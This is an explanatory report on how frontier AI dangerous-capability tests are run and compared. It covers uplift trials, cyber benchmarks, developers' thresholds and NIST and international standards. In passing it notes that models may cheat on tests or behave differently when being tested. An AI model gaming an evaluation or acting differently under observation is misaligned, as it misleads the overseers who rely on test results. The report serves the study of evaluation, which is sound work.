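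In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools, such as the ability to run programs, and works through many steps on its own in a simulated environment. Testers usually report the share of attempts that succeed, but some instead report how long a task the model can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute found that this length was doubling every few months for cyber tasks, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

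OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, a problem called contamination, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra succeeded much more often on this test than OpenAI's previous model did. But 20 tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model solved 10 of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could be from 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence.

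In expert red-teaming, skilled people try to get the model to do something dangerous or help with it. The result is often a finding that the model can do something, rather than a success rate. For example, experts who tested Astra found that it could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. One success shows that a capability exists, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the experts may have missed the right approach. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that red-teaming often lacks the controls needed to show how much difference the model made.

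An uplift study supplies those controls by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The result is a difference or ratio between the two groups. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly measure how much the model helps people.

### One uplift study in full

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public study of this kind in a physical biology laboratory, in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from fields outside biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models did not have the usual filters for dangerous requests.

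Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

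| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. These results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

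Other outcomes suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in cell-growth success rates at least as large as the observed one about 6% of the time. The figure was 2.5% among regular attenders, but that analysis leaves out 25 people, and cell growth was only one of several tasks the researchers compared. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The analysis that produced the pooled estimate of 1.42 also gave an 86% probability that AI helped at all, but the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished.

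The models may still have helped despite this null result, but a very large effect is unlikely for these people, tasks and models, since the upper limit of the pooled estimate is about 2.6. Good scores on question sets did not lead to large gains in the laboratory. This was partly because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. The users may also not have made full use of the models, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

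The study is also a limited guide to real attacks. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But developers have since released much stronger models, and a practised user might get more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

After the study ended, the researchers reduced the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They did this before learning which results came from which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one group. The kilogram committee, by contrast, loosened its condition after seeing the data. One of the study's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

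### Why uplift studies are hard to compare

Another study seems to contradict this one, but the two measured different things. In the second study, as CSIS describes it, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure with a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. They did not have to carry out the plan.

The figure of 4.7 is also easy to misread, because it is a ratio of odds rather than success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 34% with AI, which is 3.4 times as high. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high. Comparing the figure with Hong and colleagues' ratios therefore requires the success rates as well.

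Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running one. Two of the interviewers' co-authors, Hong and Roberts-Gaal, also worked on the laboratory trial. The 16 studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and differed in many other ways:

- **The comparison group.** Some studies gave it only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. A model might double people's success compared with a search engine but add nothing compared with last year's AI model.
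- **The model.** Developers can change a model during a study without announcing it. One expert noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants got access to two new models partway through, so the results describe a changing set of tools.
- **The people.** Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and skills differ. People also get better at using AI, so the same group might do better six months later with the same model.
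- **The route to harm.** A study has to pick one or a few routes. If AI does not help with those, it might still help with others.

Researchers can't simply rerun an uplift study on a new model, as they can a question set, because they would have to recruit new participants. Secrecy makes it even harder to compare results. One expert complained that developers often did not report whether participants had a day or a week. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be public. Only one of the experts worked for an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence about independent studies than about the companies' own.

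The experts suggested shared libraries of tasks, conventions for choosing comparison groups, and access to fixed versions of models. These would make the studies easier to compare, but researchers would still need new participants for each model.

### What a score belongs to

Tests without human participants can also give different results for the same model. Suppose one tester gives a model a single attempt at each of a set of cyber tasks, and it solves 30% of them. A second tester allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt at every task had an independent 30% chance of success, the second tester would report:

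1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 97%

If the model instead always solved the same 30% of tasks and always failed the rest, the second tester would still report 30%. A real model would probably fall in between. Neither tester has made a mistake, because a score describes a model together with its tools, its prompts, the time and computing power it is allowed, and the person or program that grades it. "Cyber capability" alone is too vague to define what is being measured, as is "blood pressure" without the position of the arm.

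Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. It matters in tests of dangerous capabilities because a determined attacker would make the same effort. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the strongest settings and the best available supporting software on a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. The scores it published for Astra are for a version with special access for advanced security work, so ordinary users might not get the same results.

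Averaging different testers' scores is risky because poor elicitation usually lowers a score. In a kilogram comparison, errors can go in either direction, so a weighted mean makes sense. In a capability test, the highest result may be the most informative, as it is for attacks on biometric systems. But a high score can also be wrong, for example because of contamination, a lenient grader or a model that cheated. Someone comparing two scores therefore needs a full description of both tests.

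Even if all testers agreed on a score, it might not be valid for the test's purpose. Two laboratories could both find that a model answers 90% of virology questions correctly, but that score could be a poor guide to whether the model would help a novice carry out experiments.

### Three developers' thresholds

OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the capability levels at which each company takes extra precautions.

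| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risk domains | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and cybersecurity |
| Named levels | High, Critical | None; four separate thresholds | Tracked, Critical |
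| Threshold for weapons misuse | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Tracked and critical levels covering all four kinds of weapon |
| Evidence | Automated tests with preset warning scores, further studies if needed, then overall judgment | A reasoned case in a risk report, with no detailed list of tests fixed in advance | Early-warning tests and an overall assessment of capabilities and risk |

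OpenAI's version may not last long. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold for cybersecurity when it assessed Astra in September. Anthropic's policy was still current on 2 December, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

The companies use some of the same words differently. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the higher of two levels, and "tracked" describes a whole risk domain. At Google DeepMind, a "tracked" level is a lower threshold within a domain. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that reaching this threshold triggers an assessment before the model gets to a "critical" level. Anyone told that a model has reached a critical level therefore needs to know which company's definition is being used.

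OpenAI and Anthropic have very similar biological thresholds, but OpenAI's covers help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that helped only with production could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline date for this threshold, but for novel weapons it suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An earlier baseline makes a new model look more dangerous, because the measurement then includes help that people could already get from older models.

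The lists of domains also differ. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind groups nuclear weapons with biological ones, but OpenAI researches nuclear risks but does not track them closely, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability closely is that testers can measure it. This keeps the thresholds testable, but a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure gets less scrutiny.

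One of Anthropic's criteria for AI that speeds up AI research is that the rate of progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If normal progress made AI development nine times as effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective. One of OpenAI's criteria for its Critical level is that a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The two companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence about automated research.

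Anthropic's threshold can also apply to the company as a whole. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its report on the new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

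### How existing classifications sort the tests

OpenAI and other organizations have also published ways of classifying capabilities and tests.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk domains | Domain | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI's types of evaluation | Method and cost | Automated "scalable evaluations", more intensive "deep dives" |
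| OpenAI's biological tests | Stage of harm | Five stages, from the idea to the release |
| Paskov and colleagues | Method | Question sets, red-teaming, long agent tasks, uplift studies |
| CSIS | Actor and distance to harm | Novices, experts, organizations and states, each with different resources |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) sorts tests in several ways, starting with domain. Its section on weapons then separates assessments against the critical and tracked levels from additional question-type tests and outside testing.

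CSIS compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate above it. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, such as equipment, money and trained staff, while a novice has few. The same AI model may supply the laboratory's last missing rung but leave the novice far below the gate. CSIS therefore wants each test to specify the outcome, the actor, the obstacle that AI removes, how much easier or faster the task becomes, the obstacles that remain, and whether the capability also helps defenders. These details describe a test's context much better than a domain label does, but CSIS does not supply a unit for the distance to harm, so two testers could still disagree about how far a model had moved someone toward harm.

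A single test can be classified by all of these principles at once. Hong and colleagues' trial was a biology uplift study that tested novices on laboratory work. The study that reported the 4.7-fold odds was also a biology uplift study with non-experts, but it tested them on planning. Labelling both as "biological uplift studies" would hide this difference, which best explains their results.

### How much the developers agree on

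Agreement is most advanced on vocabulary. Paskov and colleagues find that "human uplift study" has become the accepted term in AI policy, although they consider it a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. The names for levels still conflict. Developers only partly agree on the definition of the quantity being measured. They share some broad concerns, such as help for novices who want biological weapons, but they don't share a baseline or an exact outcome.

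Developers have no common method for testing whether a model has crossed a threshold, though government bodies are working on shared guidance. Developers come closest to one when they use the same published question set, but the laboratory trial showed that scores on these sets can be poor predictors of what people manage to do with a model.

Acceptance thresholds are the least settled. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a number for "meaningful" or "significant" help with biological weapons. If a better study confirmed that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical laboratory task, readers still couldn't tell from either company's wording whether that was enough. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests, but its advisers weigh all the evidence and its leadership decides. Anthropic has also changed two of its four thresholds since its previous report, according to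 its August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge whether each company's case is adequate.

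## Who is writing AI test standards and what they have agreed

Government bodies, standards committees and independent researchers have started to write the common guidance that AI developers lack, and NIST has published the most. Most of this guidance dates from 2026, much of it is still in draft, and almost all of it is voluntary.

### The American testing centre

NIST's centre for testing advanced AI began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the new term has the existing legal definition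 of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so "SI" includes quite simple software. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but readers of federal documents can treat "SI" as "AI".

The centre's job is to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre also makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its other duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. CAISSI therefore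 has a stake in whose method becomes the standard, and other governments have reason to consider that when they read its proposals.

CAISI can't make anyone use its results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 commentary, credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The old federal computing standards were at least nominally binding on agencies.

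### Automated benchmarks

In an automated benchmark, a program runs a model through a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers. NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to such tests, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. It includes a glossary and groups its practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

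NIST called the practices preliminary. It asked for comments by 31 March on which practices testers had already widely adopted, which were only emerging, and which terms the field should use in the same way. Its guidance covers how to run and report a benchmark, so two laboratories could follow it while using entirely different questions. Their scores would not be comparable, though good reports would help readers see why.

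One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, came from researchers at Princeton, who scored 14 leading models on twelve measures of reliability using more than 500 benchmark runs. They argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that NIST should make reliability an objective of testing from the start. They describe their findings as preliminary.

Accuracy doesn't show how reliably a model solves each task. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate on a set of 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt. A business that needs three successes in a row can expect them on 80 tasks with the first model, but on only about 51 with the second. An attacker who needs just one success in three tries can expect it on 80 tasks with the first model and about 99 with the second. The less reliable model is therefore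 more useful to the attacker if failed attempts have few consequences. Testers of dangerous capabilities need to report reliability as well as accuracy, but they can't assume that a more reliable model is more dangerous.

### What a benchmark score estimates

NIST published a companion report, AI 800-3, in February 2026. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes the report's central distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance across a broader population of similar questions. The two can differ, and testers have to calculate them differently.

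In a hypothetical benchmark, a model attempts each of 25 questions ten times. It always gets 10 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 5 right half the time. Its average score is 50%, but the uncertainty in that score depends on what the tester wants to know.

| What the tester estimates | Source of uncertainty | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 25 questions | The model's answers vary on 5 of them | 47% to 53% |
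| Accuracy on similar questions | The 25 may be unusually easy or hard | 31% to 69% |

A tester who treated all 250 answers as independent would get a range of 44% to 56%, which is wrong for both purposes. Making 100 attempts at each question would narrow the first range to about one point either way but hardly change the second. To narrow the second, the tester would have to write more questions.

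This affects comparisons between laboratories. If a second laboratory wrote 25 new questions of the same kind and the model scored 35%, the two results would still be compatible as estimates of generalized accuracy, because with so few questions a gap of up to about 25 points could easily be due to chance.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report itself, recommend a family of methods called generalized linear mixed models. A simple version is:

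log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that the model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It falls to 12% if the question is 2 units harder and rises to 88% if it is 2 units easier. The tester estimates how widely difficulty varies, then averages p over that distribution to get generalized accuracy. The method also estimates how hard each question is, which can reveal weaknesses in the benchmark.

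The method can measure uncertainty more precisely than simpler ones, but only if its assumptions hold. Testers commonly assume that question difficulty follows a bell curve. The invented benchmark would fit that assumption badly, because most of its questions were either trivial or impossible for the model.

Generalized accuracy is usually the better measurand for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker's problems will not be the ones in the benchmark. But someone has to decide which questions count as similar. If all 25 questions concern one laboratory technique, the result provides little information about the rest of the work needed to make a weapon. AI 800-3 goes further than a vocabulary by helping to define the quantity that a score estimates, but it doesn't establish that the score is valid.

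### Custom tests and hidden tests

In the summer of 2026, NIST launched two projects that take almost opposite approaches to comparing AI systems. It announced the first, the AI Technology Evaluation, on 27 July. The programme covers selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring, and keeps the test data hidden from developers. Researchers can contribute new data and tasks, on which NIST then tests leading models, and developers can submit their own models.

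The arrangement closely resembles NIST's face recognition tests. It can produce comparable results without a committee first agreeing on anything, because one organization runs every test. Unlike a face recognition algorithm, which arrives as a finished product, a general AI model may do much better with good tools and prompts, so NIST's choice of these would affect the ranking.

The second project is a draft numbered AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST released on 7 August. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organization using the framework works through four stages to design its own evaluation, made up of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it cares about. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Comments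 closed on 6 October.

Like NIST's cybersecurity framework, the AI 200-2 draft leaves the measures to each organization. A hospital and a bank that both followed it would probably end up with different events, which wouldn't matter to either of them. Such differences would be a serious problem for a government comparing two developers' claims about cyberattacks, so the draft suits a company choosing software for its own use better than it suits a regulator.

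CAISSI also works with companies on individual tests. In October, Scale, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem should help government agencies judge the chemistry risks AI models pose. Everyone who uses such a benchmark gets the same questions, but its score is a procedure-defined quantity, and agencies still have to decide what score is worrying.

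### A taxonomy of attacks on AI

NIST has shown that it can write a detailed taxonomy in a related field. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft, SP 2400-102, that classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It sorts attacks by type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also has a glossary and two indexes, one for attacks on AI agents, so that other documents can refer to an exact entry. Comments are open until 18 December.

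The taxonomy covers attacks against AI rather than attacks carried out with its help, but its design would suit dangerous-capability tests, which testers also need to sort by several principles at once. NIST based the terms on existing literature and conversations with experts, and could name attacks without first settling how to measure their severity. It intends the taxonomy to inform later standards.

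### Uplift: one word, several quantities

When NIST released its benchmark guide in January, it expected to write guidance on other kinds of tests later. On 24 November it opened a draft of such guidance, SP 2400-801, for comment, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are due by 22 February 2027, so the practices in the draft could still change.

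Organizations already use the word "uplift" in different ways, and any guidance on uplift has to address this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares four uses.

| Organization | How it uses "uplift" |
|---|---|
| RAND, a research institute | Any increase in human performance from access to AI |
| UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) | How bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks |
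| Anthropic | Similar, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but no methodological definition |
| OpenAI | Rarely used; changes in performance from one version of a model to the next |

If programmers finish their work 20% sooner with an AI model, RAND would count that as uplift and the British institute would not. If a new model scores 60% on a test where its predecessor scored 40%, only OpenAI would call the gain uplift, because no person took part in the test. The documents that Kelly and colleagues compare date from 2024 and 2025, so some of these organizations may have changed their usage since. In a late 2025 description of its work, NIST used the word broadly, listing uplift studies that measure AI's effect on productivity.

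Like Paskov and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues object that the word "uplift" presupposes an improvement. Kelly's group describes its subject as "AI evaluation RCTs" (randomized controlled trials).

### Proposed rules for trials

For these trials, Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines, grouped under five principles. Four of the principles are standard in social science. A trial should measure the ability it claims to measure, show that AI caused the difference, make clear which people and situations the result applies to, and have enough data to support its conclusion. The fifth asks researchers to publish enough for others to check the work. Each guideline is written as a requirement, with reasons and instructions, but the guidelines are a proposal in a conference paper and nobody has to adopt them.

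Some of the guidance deals with problems that are particularly acute with AI. Researchers should use the same version of the model throughout a study and watch for people in the comparison group who secretly use AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a fifth of the comparison group cheats, its success rate rises to 14% and the measured ratio between the two groups' success rates falls from 3 to about 2.1, so the study would understate the danger.

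Researchers commonly accept a new finding as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. More debatably, Kelly and colleagues propose lowering this threshold to 0.5% for novel causal claims. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, a trial would then need about 70% more participants. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which had 153 people, would have needed roughly 260. Its most favourable result for AI, on cell growth among regular attenders, would have fallen well short of the new threshold.

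A strict limit makes sense for claims that AI improves teaching or medicine, where false positives waste money. In a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. Kelly and colleagues also ask for effect sizes with confidence intervals rather than just a verdict of significant or not, which are probably more useful to a safety team. An interval that runs up to a threefold increase is a reason for caution even if it also includes zero effect.

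Kelly and colleagues want the strength of a study's claims to depend on how much of the work outsiders can check. Their rules on openness have four levels. At the first, researchers disclose whether they followed each practice, such as registering their plan in advance. At the second, they share the data and materials, and at the third, an independent party verifies them. At the fourth, others test whether the result holds up by repeating the analysis, analysing the same data differently or collecting new data.

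*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, that developers report the scores of people alone, the AI model alone and people using the model, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. Suppose people score 20 alone, the model scores 50 alone and people using the model score 45. People do 2.25 times as well with the model, but the model does better by itself. Reporting only the ratio would hide that an attacker might do best by leaving the model to work alone.

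McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. According to Kelly and colleagues, its criteria cover six areas and are intended to make evaluations easier to reproduce and compare, but it explicitly excludes randomized trials. A developer reporting both a question set and a randomized uplift study would therefore need at least two sets of rules.

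### The International Network

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 members met company representatives and technical organizations in San Diego, and on 13 February 2026 the network published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus".

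Publishing the open questions next to the agreed practices was sensible. It lets members agree on part of a subject without pretending to agree on the rest, and researchers can see where to work next. The kilogram committee did something similar when it recorded that its data had failed a consistency test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed this in July with more practical advice. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how to design a test protocol, run elicitation experiments, write and debug the code, and track results. It too is limited to automated evaluations, in which a program, often another AI model, grades the answers. The network chose these because they work at large scale and apply the same test consistently to different models.

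The agreement between NIST and the network is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had reached the same practices separately. NIST's centre founded the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST notes that the consensus reflects many of the centre's efforts, including AI 800-2, and the July document links to the same draft. Still, the other members did not have to accept the American approach, and because they did, testers in Singapore and Washington now have some of the same instructions.

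### ISO and the European committee

ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, SC 42, has written testing standards, mostly for AI systems in general. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers measuring the performance of programs that sort things into categories, such as healthy and diseased tissue. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from 2025, applies the software testing series that provoked the "Stop 29119" petition to AI systems. Both are Technical Specifications, not full international standards. The committee has also planned a part of the 42119 series on red-teaming.

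NIST has tried to speed up this process with "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public input and then offers to standards committees. In 2025 NIST released an outline for one on AI testing and invited comments by 12 September. The outline proposed a general framework for designing suitable tests, which would fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. An early draft gives NIST a chance to shape the text before countries settle their positions, an advantage that Büthe and Mattli thought American organizations usually lacked.

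In Europe, the committee in charge is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In 2023 the European Commission asked the two bodies for standards to support the EU's AI Act, including standards on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The original deadline was the end of April 2025, and they missed it. The standards concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so they would not include tests of whether a general model can help make a weapon.

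### The EU code and the White House accord

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but such protocols hardly exist for dangerous capabilities. Until European standards are available, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

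Unlike NIST's guidance, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, names the risks that every signatory must assess. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must assess the risk of cyberattacks even if their own policies set no threshold for it.

The code also calls for scientifically rigorous tests and enough elicitation to match what the relevant attackers could achieve. In many cases, developers must bring in independent evaluators. Acceptable methods include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies. But each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, giving its reasons, so two signatories could follow the code, get the same result, and differ on whether to release the model.

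The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by leading American AI companies. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such standards could specify who has to run tests and who must see the results, while leaving the content of the tests to each company.

### What the documents share

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Level of agreement |
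|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed in March | Vocabulary and part of the test method, for benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published | Definition of the quantity, for benchmark scores |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, comments closed in October | A way to design tests, with no common test |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft, comments open until February | Proposed practices for uplift |
| International Network's two documents | Published | Part of the test method, for automated evaluations |
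| EU code of practice | In use | A list of risks and general demands on testing |
| Kelly and colleagues | Independent proposal | Design and reporting of trials |
| STREAM | Independent proposal | Reporting, for chemical and biological tests |

Only the EU code is backed by law. Most of the other documents explain how to run a test carefully and describe it fully. Rival organizations can accept that guidance without giving up their own tests, so in the earlier payoff table they lose little by switching. The guidance is most developed for automated benchmarks, while official guidance on uplift studies is only beginning.

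None of the finished documents sets a common baseline for measuring uplift, a fixed amount of effort for elicitation, or an acceptance threshold for a dangerous capability. The biometric standards also left buyers and regulators to set the pass mark, but they first defined the error rates it would apply to.

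## What stands in the way of agreement on AI tests

Government testers now share some advice on how to run and report a benchmark, but they have no common test of a dangerous capability and no agreed limit. Some of the obstacles, such as rival commercial interests, are familiar from earlier standards. Others hardly arose when standards bodies were measuring things like blood pressure or weight. AI testers may need to keep their protocols secret, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

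### Secret tests and a secret threshold

The kilogram laboratories published their methods in detail, so rivals could check them for mistakes. A tester who did the same with a biological weapons test might show an attacker which steps matter most. Published questions and answers could also end up in the next model's training data. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Memorized answers could explain the gap, but the newer flaws may also have been harder.

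The American government has chosen to keep its own cyber tests secret. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified process for assessing AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

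The order therefore calls for an acceptance threshold, which the public guidance lacks. But other countries can't adopt the threshold without seeing it, and developers can't check their own models against it unless the agencies share their assessments. The order allows the agencies to do so "as appropriate".

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Outside review would add time and cost, but it would probably catch some technical mistakes.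 It would do less to reassure foreign governments, because the centres already work for the agencies whose tests they would be checking.

Testers can also keep the questions secret and publish everything else. NIST does this with face recognition. Developers never see the test photographs, but NIST publishes how it calculates the error rates. AI developers also have secrets, including the models themselves. In March 2026 the American testing centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computing between organizations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. Ideally, a government could test a model without seeing how it works, the developer would never see the questions, and both would get the score.

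The agreement covers research, so it doesn't show that the method is ready for the largest models. Sealing a test also keeps outsiders from noticing a wrong answer key or a badly chosen task. But a tester can usually reveal which harm a test concerns, what kind of attacker it represents and what tools the model had, without revealing the questions. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to sharing tests than to sharing a taxonomy of them.

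### Tests that wear out

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulations. It also gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

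| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate network) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
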